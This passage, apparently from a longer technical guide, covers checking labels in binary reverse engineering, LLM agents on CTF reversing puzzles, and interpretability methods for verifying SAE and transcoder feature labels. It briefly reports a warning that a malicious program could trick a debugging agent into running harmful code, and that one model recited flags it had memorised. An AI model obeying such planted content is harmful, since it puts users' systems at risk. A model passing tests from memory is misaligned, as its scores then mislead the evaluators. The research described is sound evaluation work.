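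Other programs are hard to start. One participant was studying software from a cheap camera that relied on memory shared with other parts of the device. He thought he could probably run it in an emulator, a program that imitates the camera's hardware, but he expected that setting that up would take a while, so he read the code instead. Nine of the 16 participants resorted to reading code line by line, either because it was simple or because running it would take too much effort. Even when a program runs easily, switching to a debugger takes effort, and 14 participants had to copy addresses or values by hand between the debugger and the tool they used to read the code.

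### AI agents that run the program

Language models can now do some of this work as agents, which choose tools, read the results and decide what to do next. In *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems*, Radey, West and Fawaz (2026) found that every agent they reviewed that could run programs also read the programs' code. One system gives the model commands to set a breakpoint, continue and step through instructions, plus a fourth that runs any debugger command. Radey, West and Fawaz warn that a malicious program might trick an agent with this much freedom into running harmful code. Agents also take time to think between steps, so a program that checks its own timing can easily detect them.

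To learn where such agents fail, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (*Reveree*, 2026) gave nine Claude and GPT-5 models 88 puzzles from hacking competitions. In each puzzle, the agent has to recover a secret string, called a flag, usually by working out how a program checks its input. The researchers scored each attempt on eight stages rather than only on whether it found the flag. They used simple rules to score the stages that leave a trace, such as running a disassembler, and another language model to judge the stages that require understanding. This model agreed with a human expert on 53 of 60 such judgements.

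The table gives the percentage of attempts that reached six of the stages on NYU-CTF, the harder of the two puzzle collections.

| Stage | Solved attempts | Unsolved attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Disassembled or decompiled the program | 64 | 82 |
| Understood the relevant branches | 54 | 54 |
| Recognised the core algorithm | 76 | 46 |
| Named the algorithm | 44 | 21 |
| Stated what a valid input must satisfy | 49 | 19 |
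| Built a solver | 81 | 54 |

The unsuccessful agents could easily open the program and map its structure, but they fell behind when they had to work out what the central code did. Giving them more money, more rounds or an instruction not to give up fixed only 10 to 15 percent of the failures it targeted. Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked ability more than resources. Newer models have come out since, and the exact rates will soon be out of date.

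Recognising an algorithm here means spotting its central operation, such as a loop that combines each byte with a constant, and naming it means identifying it as, for instance, the cipher RC4. Fewer than half of the successful attempts named the algorithm, because an agent can write a script that reverses a loop without knowing the algorithm's name. A cautious analyst can likewise describe the operations without naming the algorithm. Doing so would have avoided the mistake of calling Storm Worm's decryption loop TEA.

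Failed attempts spent more of their steps running and debugging the program than successful ones did. This doesn't mean running programs is a bad idea, since an agent stuck on a hard puzzle has more reason to try it. Successful agents tended to go from reading the code to writing a solver, which is also a runtime check, because a solver based on a misreading of the code will usually produce the wrong flag. But a correct flag doesn't prove that the agent understood the code. On the easier collection, picoCTF, only 6 percent of successful attempts disassembled or decompiled anything, and one model could recite two of the 27 flags from the puzzle descriptions alone.

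Some systems make the agent state a guess and then test it. *Veritas* (2026) looks for vulnerabilities in stripped binaries and tests each suspected one in a debugger. If the program crashes, an agent checks that it crashed in the predicted place, because a crash somewhere else would be evidence of a different fault. *LOHRE* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to data structures, such as the record that `sub_401580` fills in. An earlier system had described a function as searching a tree when it actually searched a hash table, which stores items in numbered slots. The description was plausible, and the system did not test it.

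LOHRE tests one field of a structure at a time by running the function twice in an emulator. It had not determined whether an 8-byte field in the hash table was an ordinary number or a pointer, the address of something else in memory. In the first run, LOHRE put a pointer to a small made-up structure in the field, and the function continued its search. In the second, it put in a number of the same size. The function used the number as an address and crashed, so the field was a pointer.

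To compare the two runs, LOHRE calculates how far each one got:

depth = different blocks of code reached + calls to outside functions

If the first run reaches 20 blocks and makes 1 outside call, and the second reaches 6 blocks and makes none, their depths are 21 and 6, which favours the pointer. The measure is crude, because a wrong guess can send the program into a long error-handling routine. This happened with 9.7 percent of wrong guesses, and another 28 percent made no difference to the depth. LOHRE therefore also records what the function did with the field's value, such as using it as an address or passing it to a known library function.

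On a standard set of test programs, Jiang and colleagues found that LOHRE recovered 57.9 percent of structure layouts correctly, compared with 19.3 percent without the runs, even though the emulator failed in 16.2 percent of cases, often because a library was missing. LOHRE also reuses its guesses from one function to the next, which could spread mistakes the way renaming does. But when a run contradicts a guess from another function, LOHRE lowers its confidence in that guess and tests it again.

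Running the code helped much less with names. The share of variable names that LOHRE got right rose only from 26.1 to 31.5 percent on the same programs, though it rose from 12.4 to 30.6 percent on a set of Windows services. The scoring was strict, so `readInput` counted as wrong if the programmer had written `read_input`. Still, a crash can show that a field holds an address but not what the programmer kept there. To work that out, LOHRE relies mainly on the surrounding code and the library functions it calls.

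## Checking a feature label against the network's connections

A disassembler lists a function's callers. A researcher has to calculate the equivalent list for a feature from the network's weights.

A feature gets its value from the tokens of the input, from features in earlier layers, and from attention heads, the units that make up an attention part. Its output affects features in later layers and the score the model gives to each possible next token. A function's caller both supplies its arguments and receives its result, but a feature's input comes from one set of parts and its output goes to another, so a label has to fit both sets. The input connections are evidence about what triggers the feature and how the network computes it, and the output connections are evidence about how the network uses it.

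### The strength of one link

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, showed how to calculate the strength of a link between two transcoder features. The later feature's total is its bias plus a weighted sum of the values in the residual stream, which is the sum of what the earlier parts of the network have added. Multiplying the feature's encoder weights by this sum gives the same result as multiplying them by each piece and adding the products, so each earlier part makes a separate contribution to the total.

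The transcoder splits an MLP's output further, into one decoder vector per active feature, each multiplied by that feature's activation. One earlier feature therefore contributes:

contribution = earlier activation × (earlier decoder · later encoder)

Suppose the earlier feature's decoder vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the later feature's encoder vector is (0.5, 1, 0.2). Their dot product is 0.3 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.1. At a token where the earlier feature has an activation of 4, it adds 4.4 to the later feature's total. If the bias is −3 and nothing else contributes, the later feature has an activation of 1.4. If another part of the network contributes −2, the total is −0.6 and the later feature is off, even though the dot product is still 1.1.

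Unlike the 4, which changes from token to token, the 1.1 is the same for every input, so it is the closest thing in a network to a cross-reference in a binary.

SAE features on either side of an MLP have no such fixed link, because the MLP's response to one feature depends on everything else in its input. A researcher can measure the effect on one text at a time. As Dunefsky and colleagues point out, such a test might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature in one text, but not whether Polish surnames always do this or whether English surnames do it too. The transcoder's dot product applies to every input, provided that the transcoder imitates the MLP well.

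The calculation also needs two simplifications. A transformer rescales the stream before each part reads it, and Dunefsky and colleagues treat the scaling factor as a constant for the token in question. They also treat attention scores as fixed. An attention head computes these scores to set how much it takes from each token, then passes what it takes through a fixed matrix. The matrix fits easily into the formula above, but the scores depend on the input in a complicated way, so they use the values from the run. The result shows what information a head moved but not why the head took it from that token. Indirect calls in binaries leave analysts with a similar gap.

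### Following links back to tokens

A link from one unlabelled feature to another doesn't help much in checking a label. In a stripped binary, an analyst follows references until they reach something with a known meaning, such as a string or a library function. The equivalent in a network is to follow connections to tokens.

The model has a vector for every token in its vocabulary. The dot product of a token's vector with a feature's encoder vector shows how much the token would directly raise the feature's activation. Dunefsky and colleagues computed this product for a feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small. Among the model's more than 50,000 tokens, the highest scores went to "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to Eastern European surnames, mainly Polish ones.

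A similar calculation shows how much a feature directly raises or lowers the score of a possible next token. It takes the dot product of the feature's decoder vector with the vector the model uses to score that token.

The two projections are most useful together. GPT-2 small can complete "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a number above 37. Dunefsky and colleagues looked at the features in the eleventh layer whose activations varied most across 100 prompts of this kind. They traced the top three back to input tokens through an attention head and forward to the next token. Each feature responded most to start years in a certain range, raised the scores of years after that range, and lowered the scores of earlier ones. Both projections therefore support a label such as "start year in this range, so predict a later one".

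Projections onto tokens cover only the direct path, so they can fail badly in deeper layers. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe a feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, that responds to the word "all". The tokens with the strongest direct links to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. A feature in layer 18 explains the behaviour much better. It has strong direct links from "All", "all" and "ALL", and a very strong link to the layer 20 feature.

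### Labelling nine features without seeing their text

A researcher who has already read the text that activates a feature can easily notice only the connections that fit that text. Dunefsky and colleagues avoided this by labelling features from their connections alone and looking at the text afterwards. They picked features at random from the ninth layer of GPT-2 small. Their rules barred them from looking at the tokens in any prompt and let them refer to prompts and tokens only by number. They could still calculate activations and connections on those prompts, and they could use anything that doesn't depend on the input, including projections onto tokens.

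Feature 355's activation exceeded 11 on 11 of the 12,800 prompts tested. One of these, prompt 5701, was chosen for closer analysis. The feature had an activation of 11.91 at token 37, and the next step was to calculate which earlier features and attention heads contributed most to it.

Two first-layer features contributed strongly from token 37. Their projections onto input tokens gave variants of the semicolon, so token 37 was probably a semicolon. A third feature, in the seventh layer, also contributed from token 37, and its strongest links came from the same two features.

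The researchers then looked at what attention heads had brought in from earlier tokens. They found a feature at token 36 whose top tokens were 1973, 1971, 1967 and 1966, and another at token 31 for an opening bracket. The feature at token 35 was in the seventh layer, so they looked up its strongest links from the first layer. These included links from a feature for Eastern European surnames and from one for English surnames, such as Burnett and Hawkins. The hidden text therefore seemed to be an opening bracket, some unknown tokens, a surname, a year and a semicolon.

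A second prompt gave the same bracket, year and semicolon, along with a feature whose top tokens included "Accessed", "Retrieved", "Neuroscience" and "Springer". The researchers guessed that feature 355 fires on semicolons in academic citations. When they looked at the text, they found "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)" in prompt 5701, and the other top examples were all related to citations.

One of their steps was wrong, though, because the token before the year in that text is a comma, so token 35 can't have been part of a surname. The surname feature was active on the comma after the name. The mistake did no harm, since the feature fires almost equally strongly with and without the comma, but it shows that a feature's label doesn't always describe the token where the feature is active.

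For seven of the nine features, the researchers added a fourth rule that banned looking at which first-layer features were active, because these often reveal the hidden words. (One passage in the paper mentions eight cases, but the appendix lists nine.)

| Guess from the connections | What the text showed | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Semicolons in academic citations | The same | Success |
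| The single word "All" | The same | Success |
| "Said" or "told" in an interview | The same | Success |
| "Though" or "although" at the start of a clause | The same | Success |
| Mostly uninterpretable, sometimes Cyrillic text | The same | Success |
| Past-tense synonyms of "to catch" | Forms of "caught" | Mostly a success |
| Not offering or providing something, perhaps in legal text | The same, in any kind of text | Mostly a success |
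| Phrases like "with a total estimated" | A mixture of local contexts | Failure |
| "Biology" as a subject of study | Subjects of study, including chemistry, psychology and economics | Failure |

Five successes out of nine is impressive for people who couldn't see the text, though one of the five was a correct guess that the feature had no clear meaning. The study is small and covers one layer of an old model, and the researchers judged their own guesses.

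In the "total estimated" failure, the connections on three prompts pointed to words such as "estimated", "total" and "revenue". The guess fitted many of the prompts that activated the feature most strongly, but the feature behaved quite differently on many that activated it less. The researchers had chosen the three prompts from the six on which the feature was most active. Analysing connections on a feature's strongest examples therefore shares a weakness with labelling the feature from those examples, which is that the label may not fit weaker ones.

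### WeightLens and CircuitLens

Working through one feature by hand takes a lot of effort, so Golimblevskaia and colleagues automated two versions of the process. One of them, WeightLens, uses only the fixed links. It projects a feature's encoder vector onto all the input tokens and keeps those that score at least 4 standard deviations above the average in GPT-2, or 4.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. It then calculates the feature's links from every earlier layer, keeps those more than 3 standard deviations above the average, and adds the tokens already found for the earlier features those links come from.

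WeightLens then runs the model on each candidate token by itself and drops any that don't activate the feature. Later layers inherit tokens from earlier ones, so without this step a wrong token could spread from feature to feature, as a wrong function name spreads to callers. For example, one feature in layer 21 of Gemma mainly responds to insects that live on plants, but it also has a strong link from a feature about questions and FAQ pages. Testing each token by itself removed the ones that came from that link.

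Many features never get a label this way. WeightLens found at least one confirmed token for 58.8 percent of features in GPT-2, 32.7 percent in Gemma and 25.4 percent in Llama. Most of the rest depend on context to fire, and labels based on the text that activates them were also poor.

The researchers compared WeightLens with two sets of labels that a language model had written after reading activating text. One set came from Neuronpedia, a public website about features, and the other from a method named MaxAct*, which samples 15 of the 1,000 passages with the highest activations. Language models helped to score the labels in four ways:

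- Clarity measures whether new text written to fit the label activates the feature.
- Responsiveness measures whether the feature is more active on existing text that fits the label than on ordinary text.
- Purity measures whether the feature stays off when the text doesn't fit.
- Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature's value makes the labelled concept more or less common in the model's output.

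The table averages the published scores for ten layers of Gemma, where 1 is the best possible result.

| Score | WeightLens | Neuronpedia | MaxAct* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Responsiveness | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Purity | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Faithfulness | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

WeightLens labels score high on clarity because the inputs they name do activate the feature, but low on purity because they leave out other inputs that also activate it. For example, Neuronpedia describes one layer 3 feature as firing on Python code that uses a plotting library. WeightLens confirmed the token "receptor", which does activate the feature and often appears in its top examples. It also found a strong link from a feature for "plots" and "plotted", but discarded those words because they don't activate the layer 3 feature on their own. The resulting label was accurate but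 left out the connection to plotting.

Faithfulness is close to zero for all three sets. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suspect that other features have similar effects, so changing one makes little difference. Whatever the reason, a label can score well on the first three measures and still give almost no information about how the network uses the feature.

CircuitLens handles features that depend on context. It samples 100 texts from across the feature's whole range of activations. For each text, it calculates which tokens contributed to the activation through attention heads and hides the other tokens. It then groups the texts by the features and heads that contributed, and uses a language model to describe the remaining tokens in each group.

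Checking a label against the network's connections can reveal patterns that are hard to see in highlighted text. One feature in layer 12 of Gemma seemed to fire on unrelated nouns. After CircuitLens hid the irrelevant words, the remaining text consisted of references to things already mentioned, marked by words such as "the", "this", "former" and "latter". Another feature, in layer 21, fires on "on" and certain verbs, but it mainly helps the model produce phrases such as "on the basis of", which a label based only on the activating tokens would have missed.

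On the same collection of 2.3 billion tokens, CircuitLens had an average clarity of 0.62, against 0.43 for MaxAct*, and their purity was about equal (0.64 and 0.62). With only 24 million tokens, CircuitLens's clarity fell to 0.43 and its purity to 0.45, so a method that uses the network's connections still needs a large and varied collection of text.

### Attribution graphs

CircuitLens explains one feature at a time, while an attribution graph covers all the important features in the model's answer to one prompt. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built these graphs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of every later MLP.

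Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in a small 18-layer model with the transcoder. On a set of test prompts, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original model's only half the time. They therefore add correction terms for each prompt they study, which make up the difference, and copy the attention scores from the original run. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but they warn that it may still reach the output in a different way.

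The strength of each arrow in the graph is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the link, which now includes paths through attention heads. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the least influential parts of the graph. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the behaviour explained by 20 percent. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows can remain, so the researchers group similar features by hand.

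Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph has arrows from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from there to features that promote the answer "Austin". Features for the word "capital" also have arrows to the "Austin" features, and some arrows go directly from Dallas to "Austin". The arrows from the Texas features to "Austin" are good evidence for the label "Texas", because a feature for the Dallas area would get the same input from the word "Dallas" but would be less likely to have a strong arrow to "Austin".

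However, features in the middle layers are often hard to name from text, and Ameisen and colleagues sometimes use a feature's connections when they label it. If the label "Texas" had come partly from the arrow to "Austin", that arrow couldn't also confirm the label.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are successes. One cause of failure is that the graphs don't explain attention scores. Ameisen and colleagues gave the small model "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG", but the word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. They suspect that the word mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to, which the graph takes as given. Lindsey and colleagues treat the graphs as hypotheses because they come from a substitute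 for the original model. They settled their labels before they tested the graphs by suppressing features in the original model.

### Links that do nothing

Many of the fixed links in a network are accidental. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these links interference weights and trace them to superposition, in which feature directions overlap and so have nonzero dot products.

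Suppose the later feature from the worked example, with the encoder vector (0.5, 1, 0.2), responds to board games, and an earlier feature for cake recipes has the decoder vector (0, 0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 0.6 + 0.16 = 0.76, more than two-thirds as strong as the 1.1 link. If no text ever activates both features, this link has no effect, but a researcher who reads only the weights can't see that.

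Ameisen and colleagues ran into this with a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of its strongest links had no clear relation to games. They then adjusted each link by how active the two features are together on ordinary text:

adjusted link = link × average(earlier activation × later activation) / average(later activation)

If the earlier feature has an activation of 4 whenever the later one is active, the 1.1 link becomes 4.4. The cake link becomes zero, because the product of the two activations is always zero. After this adjustment, many more of the game feature's top links made sense.

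The adjustment has two drawbacks. It moved some tiny links to the top of the ranking because the two features are often active together, so the ranking depended heavily on the sample of text. The formula also handles suppression badly. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, so the formula reduces the link between them to zero.

Ameisen and colleagues could only presume that the odd links were interference. Turner, Wu and Batson demonstrated such interference in a trained one-layer transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026). The model can correctly complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". But the strongest direct link from the token "IN" to any next token goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever that link affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The model still gets the right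 answer because other paths outweigh the link.

A link's size was a poor guide to whether it helps. Turner and colleagues measured how much each link changes the model's output on ordinary text, then removed the least effective 70 percent. The model's average prediction error rose by only 0.01, from about 3.4. A model with 2.9 million parameters has about 331 million links when they are written out individually, and the researchers estimate that keeping 99 percent of the useful effect would still require 13.6 percent of them, or about 45 million.

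One feature's strongest links would have led to the wrong label. The feature fires on line breaks in lists of code declarations, but its strongest positive links come from token positions, which suggests that it tracks how far into the text a token is. A second path, through attention, nearly cancels those links. The line-break token itself has only a weak link to the feature. Attention brings in evidence that the text is code at both line breaks and spaces, but strong negative links from the space tokens keep the feature from firing on spaces. A researcher has to add up all the paths to see this. For another feature, which fires on Chinese text, the strongest links were the ones that mattered.

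### What a label can rest on

A cross-reference in a binary either exists or doesn't, and most functions have few enough that an analyst can read them all. In a neural network, however, almost every pair of features in different layers has a link of some size. A link from a surname feature is therefore weak evidence for a feature's label unless the link is much stronger than most others and both features are active together on real text. A weak link can still matter, as the line-break token shows.

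The labels of linked features need the same caution as unconfirmed function names. The citation label was convincing because each chain of links ended in tokens, such as semicolons and years, which don't depend on anyone's guess. If the surname feature's label had been only a guess based on the texts that activate it most, it would have supported the citation label much less.

Connections are often more useful for ruling out a label than for confirming one. Suppose someone labels a feature "the two digits add up to 5", and the feature gets one separate contribution from each digit. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must have the same sum as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs contain the same four contributions and the same biases. If the feature is active on both sums that make 5, at least one of the other two totals must also be high enough to activate it, so the label must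 be wrong. Showing this doesn't require collecting examples. Ameisen and colleagues use this argument to explain why the models they studied need an intermediate step to add numbers.

The evidence also comes from transcoders, which only imitate the network's MLPs. A disassembler can make mistakes, but it lists instructions the processor runs. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced all the earlier MLPs with transcoders, the citation feature's activation on a test phrase fell from 12.5 to 4.9. Training a model with far fewer connections may not solve this problem. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication of one such attempt, presents evidence that the simple circuits researchers extract from these models may not match what the models compute.

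Substituting transcoders for a model's MLPs can hide an error in a feature's label, as happened with a feature for "caught". Dunefsky and colleagues studied the feature's connections on three prompts and guessed that it fires on past-tense synonyms of "to catch". Its top examples contained only "caught", always as a participle, so they tested two short sentences. In the original model, the feature's activation was 20.0 on "He was caught" and 0.8 on "He caught the ball". With transcoders in place of the earlier MLPs, the values were 16.5 and 9.0. The transcoders blurred the original model's sharp distinction between the two uses, and it took a pair of chosen inputs to find this.

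## Checking a feature label with chosen inputs

Dunefsky and colleagues tested their label for the "caught" feature by writing two sentences for which the label gave a definite prediction and measuring the feature's activation on each. A label needs to be checked in this way for both false negatives, where the feature stays inactive on an input that contains the concept, and false positives, where it fires on an input that doesn't.

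The texts that suggested the label can't settle either question, because the feature fired strongly on all of them.

### Building matched inputs

If two inputs differ in ten ways, any of the ten could explain a difference in activation. Researchers therefore use counterfactual inputs, which change one chosen property and keep the rest. In *Sparse Auto-Encoder Interprets Linguistic Features in Large Language Models*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) made two kinds of counterfactual for linguistic phenomena such as the past tense. A minimal pair changes only the part of the sentence that carries the phenomenon. The changed sentence is often ungrammatical ("Yesterday she walk home"), and the feature might respond to the bad grammar instead, so they also wrote grammatical counterparts, which have to change a little more.

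For each feature, they estimated how often adding the phenomenon switches the feature on and how much the feature depends on the phenomenon's presence. Their past-tense feature in Llama-3.1-8B scored 100 percent on both measures. Their metaphor feature also scored 100 percent for dependence when tested on the minimal pairs, but adding a metaphor switched it on only 68.8 percent of the time. They found the features using the same sentences they used for scoring, so selection may partly explain the perfect scores.

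Changing the concept in an input usually changes the wording too, so a researcher also needs inputs that express the concept in different words and inputs that use similar wording without the concept. The table uses made-up sentences to test three possible labels for the feature that Templeton and colleagues named "Golden Gate Bridge".

| Input | "Golden Gate Bridge" | "The phrase Golden Gate" | "San Francisco landmarks" |
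|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "We drove over the Golden Gate Bridge" | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Different concept: "We drove over the Brooklyn Bridge" | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Same concept, new wording: "We drove over the red suspension bridge from San Francisco to Marin" | Fires | Silent | Fires |
| Same wording, no concept: "We hiked in Golden Gate Highlands National Park, South Africa" | Silent | Fires | Silent |

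The Brooklyn sentence, the obvious control, doesn't distinguish between the labels. The third and fourth sentences each rule something out. To separate the first label from the last, the researcher would need another input, such as a sentence about Alcatraz.

A feature's label determines which changes to an input should leave the feature active. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that a feature for a grammatical contrast should keep working when the words change, but a feature for a particular word need not. For example, if the label is "caught, as a participle", it isn't a false negative when the feature doesn't activate on "He was captured".

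In models like GPT-2, the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the words "the ball" in "He caught the ball" had no effect on the activation at "caught". A researcher who changes the end of a sentence has to measure the activation there as well.

### Rare concepts and base rates

Most concepts are rare, so even a low false positive rate can produce more false positives than true positives. Suppose a concept occurs on 1 token in 1,000, and the feature fires on 90 percent of those tokens and 0.5 percent of the rest. In a million tokens, the feature fires on 900 of the 1,000 tokens where the concept occurs and on 4,995 of the 999,000 where it doesn't.

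share of firings that are correct = 900 / (900 + 4,995) ≈ 15%

About 85 percent of the feature's firings are unrelated to its label. For 90 percent of firings to match the label, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000.

A balanced test hides this. With 1,000 tokens that have the concept and 1,000 that don't, the same feature would fire correctly 900 times and wrongly about 5 times, so more than 99 percent of its firings would look correct. A small test can also miss the false positives, because a feature tested on only 100 tokens without the concept has a 61 percent chance of firing on none of them.

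Counting only strong activations as firings often removes many of the false positives but also creates false negatives. An error rate therefore means little unless the researcher states the activation threshold and the kind of text tested.

A sample of ordinary text rarely reveals false negatives, because it rarely includes the concept. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron labelled "year 2000 and 2001" that fires only on "2000". If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", a sample of five random texts has about a 0.5 percent chance of including it. Writing sentences that contain "2001" exposes the mistake at once. A researcher needs chosen inputs to find false negatives and a large sample of ordinary text to measure false positives.

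### One neuron, three labels

Researchers had reason to distrust top-activating texts before SAEs became popular. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied single neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early Google language model. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of particular songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Each collection would have suggested a clear label that was wrong for the other two.

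To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four collections, without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average across the collections. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons and 14 percent of the sets of random sentences, but also in 82 percent of the sets for directions that the researchers had picked at random. A pattern in a direction's top examples is therefore poor evidence that the direction means anything in particular.

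Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. Each collection covers only a narrow part of the language. BERT also represents similar sentences by similar vectors, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Finally, people see patterns easily, some more than others. One annotator found 27 patterns in 30 sets, and another found 23 in 40. They therefore recommend testing a label on several collections of text. As a control similar to the random directions, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* suggests randomising parts of the SAE or the model and checking whether the features still look meaningful.

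### Treating a label as a prediction

Huang and colleagues turned the two questions into a test by treating a label as a set of strings and checking whether the neuron fires on all of those strings and no others. They used labels that GPT-4 had written for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 had also scored each label by how well its predictions from the label matched the neuron's real activations. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8.

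To test each label for false negatives, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and put each in a sentence. To test for false positives, they searched a large body of text for strings that made the neuron fire and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fitted the label. They checked the results by hand and removed ambiguous sentences.

The neurons fired on 64 percent of the strings that fitted their labels, but only 50 percent of the strings they fired on fitted the labels. The paper calls these figures precision and recall, respectively, because it treats the label as predicting when the neuron fires. If you treat the neuron as detecting the concept, the names swap. The "days of the week" neuron, for example, fired on "Wednesday" and in a sentence about Philadelphia, but not on "Thursday". Because the test included so many strings written to fit the labels, the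 share of correct firings in ordinary text could be well below half.

These labels were among the best-scoring in the collection, and within the sample a higher GPT-4 score didn't go with a better result (the correlation was −0.1). GPT-4's scores came from ten texts per neuron, five top-activating and five random, and a sample like that would miss "2001".

SAE features should do better than single neurons, but some still miss many examples of their concept. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this without labels, so bad wording in a label could not affect the results. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 texts that activate it, asked for ten similar texts, and counted how many of the new ones activated the feature. Of 1,347 Gemma 2 2B features with high interpretability scores, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and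 23 on a fifth or fewer.

People who didn't know where each text came from rated 79 percent of the missed texts as indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83 percent of the texts that did activate the feature, so the missed texts seem to have been fair tests. Most features did well, but Tian and colleagues had to exclude about four-fifths of their sample, partly because many features were too rare to test. The remaining features may be simpler than average.

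One known cause of these gaps is feature absorption. Training pushes an SAE to use few features at once, so a "mathematics" feature may not activate on algebra if a separate "algebra" feature already does. The label "mathematics" then has an exception that the top examples don't show. SAEs with more features had lower average sensitivity, possibly because they have more of these specialised features.

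### Separate scores for separate faults

A label can fail in several ways, and a single score doesn't show which. The four scores that Golimblevskaia and colleagues used to evaluate WeightLens come from *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025). All except Faithfulness use only inputs.

For Clarity, a language model writes new texts that fit the label, and the researchers compare their activations with those of ordinary texts, pair by pair:

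Clarity = |2 × (share of pairs in which the new text has the higher activation) − 1|

Clarity is 0.8 if the new text wins 90 percent of the pairs, and 0 if it wins half, which is no better than chance. Responsiveness applies the same formula to existing texts that a language model has sorted by whether they contain the concept.

Purity is calculated by ranking those existing texts by activation, and it is lower when more texts without the concept come near the top. Suppose only the first and third texts in the ranking have the concept. Counting from the top, 1 out of 1 text has it at the first position, and 2 out of 3 have it at the third. Purity is the average of 1 and 0.67, or about 0.83.

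Puri and colleagues show how the scores separate four faults:

| Fault | Scores that fall |
|---|---|
| The label is "belt", but the feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt" | Clarity |
| The feature reacts strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words | Clarity and Purity |
| The label describes the feature's main concept, but the feature has others | Purity |
| The label is too broad | Responsiveness and Purity |

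The "belt" label is the most instructive. It does well on existing texts that strongly activate the feature, because those texts mention belts. Only new sentences about trousers and buckles reveal the problem with the label.

FADE deliberately includes many high-activation texts in its sample, so concepts are much more common there than in ordinary text. A feature with a Purity of 0.7 could therefore be wrong most of the times it fires on ordinary text.

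### The search for reasoning features

Models that solve hard problems usually write out their reasoning first, and several research groups have looked for SAE features that represent this reasoning. They typically compare activations on reasoning text with those on ordinary text and pick the features with the largest differences. But reasoning text is also full of distinctive phrases such as "wait" and "let's break this down". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the features respond to the reasoning or to the phrases.

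They required a genuine reasoning feature to be more active on reasoning than on other text, to stay inactive on other text that merely contains typical reasoning phrases, and to stay active when the text is paraphrased with its reasoning intact.

To choose candidates, they took 1,000 samples from each of two collections of written-out reasoning, one on mathematics and one on general questions, and 1,000 samples of ordinary web text. Each sample was at most 64 tokens long. They recorded a feature's highest activation on each sample and ranked the features by Cohen's d:

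d = (average on reasoning text − average on ordinary text) / standard deviation

Each configuration combined a model, a layer, a reasoning collection and a ranking method, and its top 100 features became the candidates. In the main tests, their average d ranged from 0.68 to 1.04. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one, but even with a large effect, reasoning and ordinary samples overlap a lot. In one configuration, Ma and colleagues also ranked features by how often a reasoning sample scores higher than an ordinary one, and the top 100 averaged only 67 percent.

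The next step, token injection, tested whether a feature responds to particular wording when the concept is absent. For each candidate, the researchers found the tokens and short phrases that activate it most, then inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They tried eight ways of inserting them, such as putting three tokens at the start, and kept the one with the largest effect. If the insertion raised activation by a d of at least 0.2, they counted the feature as sensitive to tokens.

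In the 14 main configurations, which covered two Gemma 3 models and a DeepSeek model, between 45 and 90 percent of the candidates were sensitive in this sense. A d of 0.2 is a low threshold, because a real reasoning feature might well respond a little to "therefore", which is some evidence of reasoning. The share of candidates with a large effect (a d of 0.8 or more) is better evidence, and it was 44 percent across the main tests.

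The remaining features got a harder test. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, received a feature's top tokens and some reasoning samples that activate it, and proposed what the feature detects. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample, five of each per round, for up to ten rounds:

- Text without reasoning that fits the proposed pattern. This counted as a false positive if its activation exceeded half of the feature's maximum on the reasoning samples.
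- A paraphrase of a top reasoning sample that keeps the meaning. This counted as a false negative if its activation stayed below 5 percent of that maximum.

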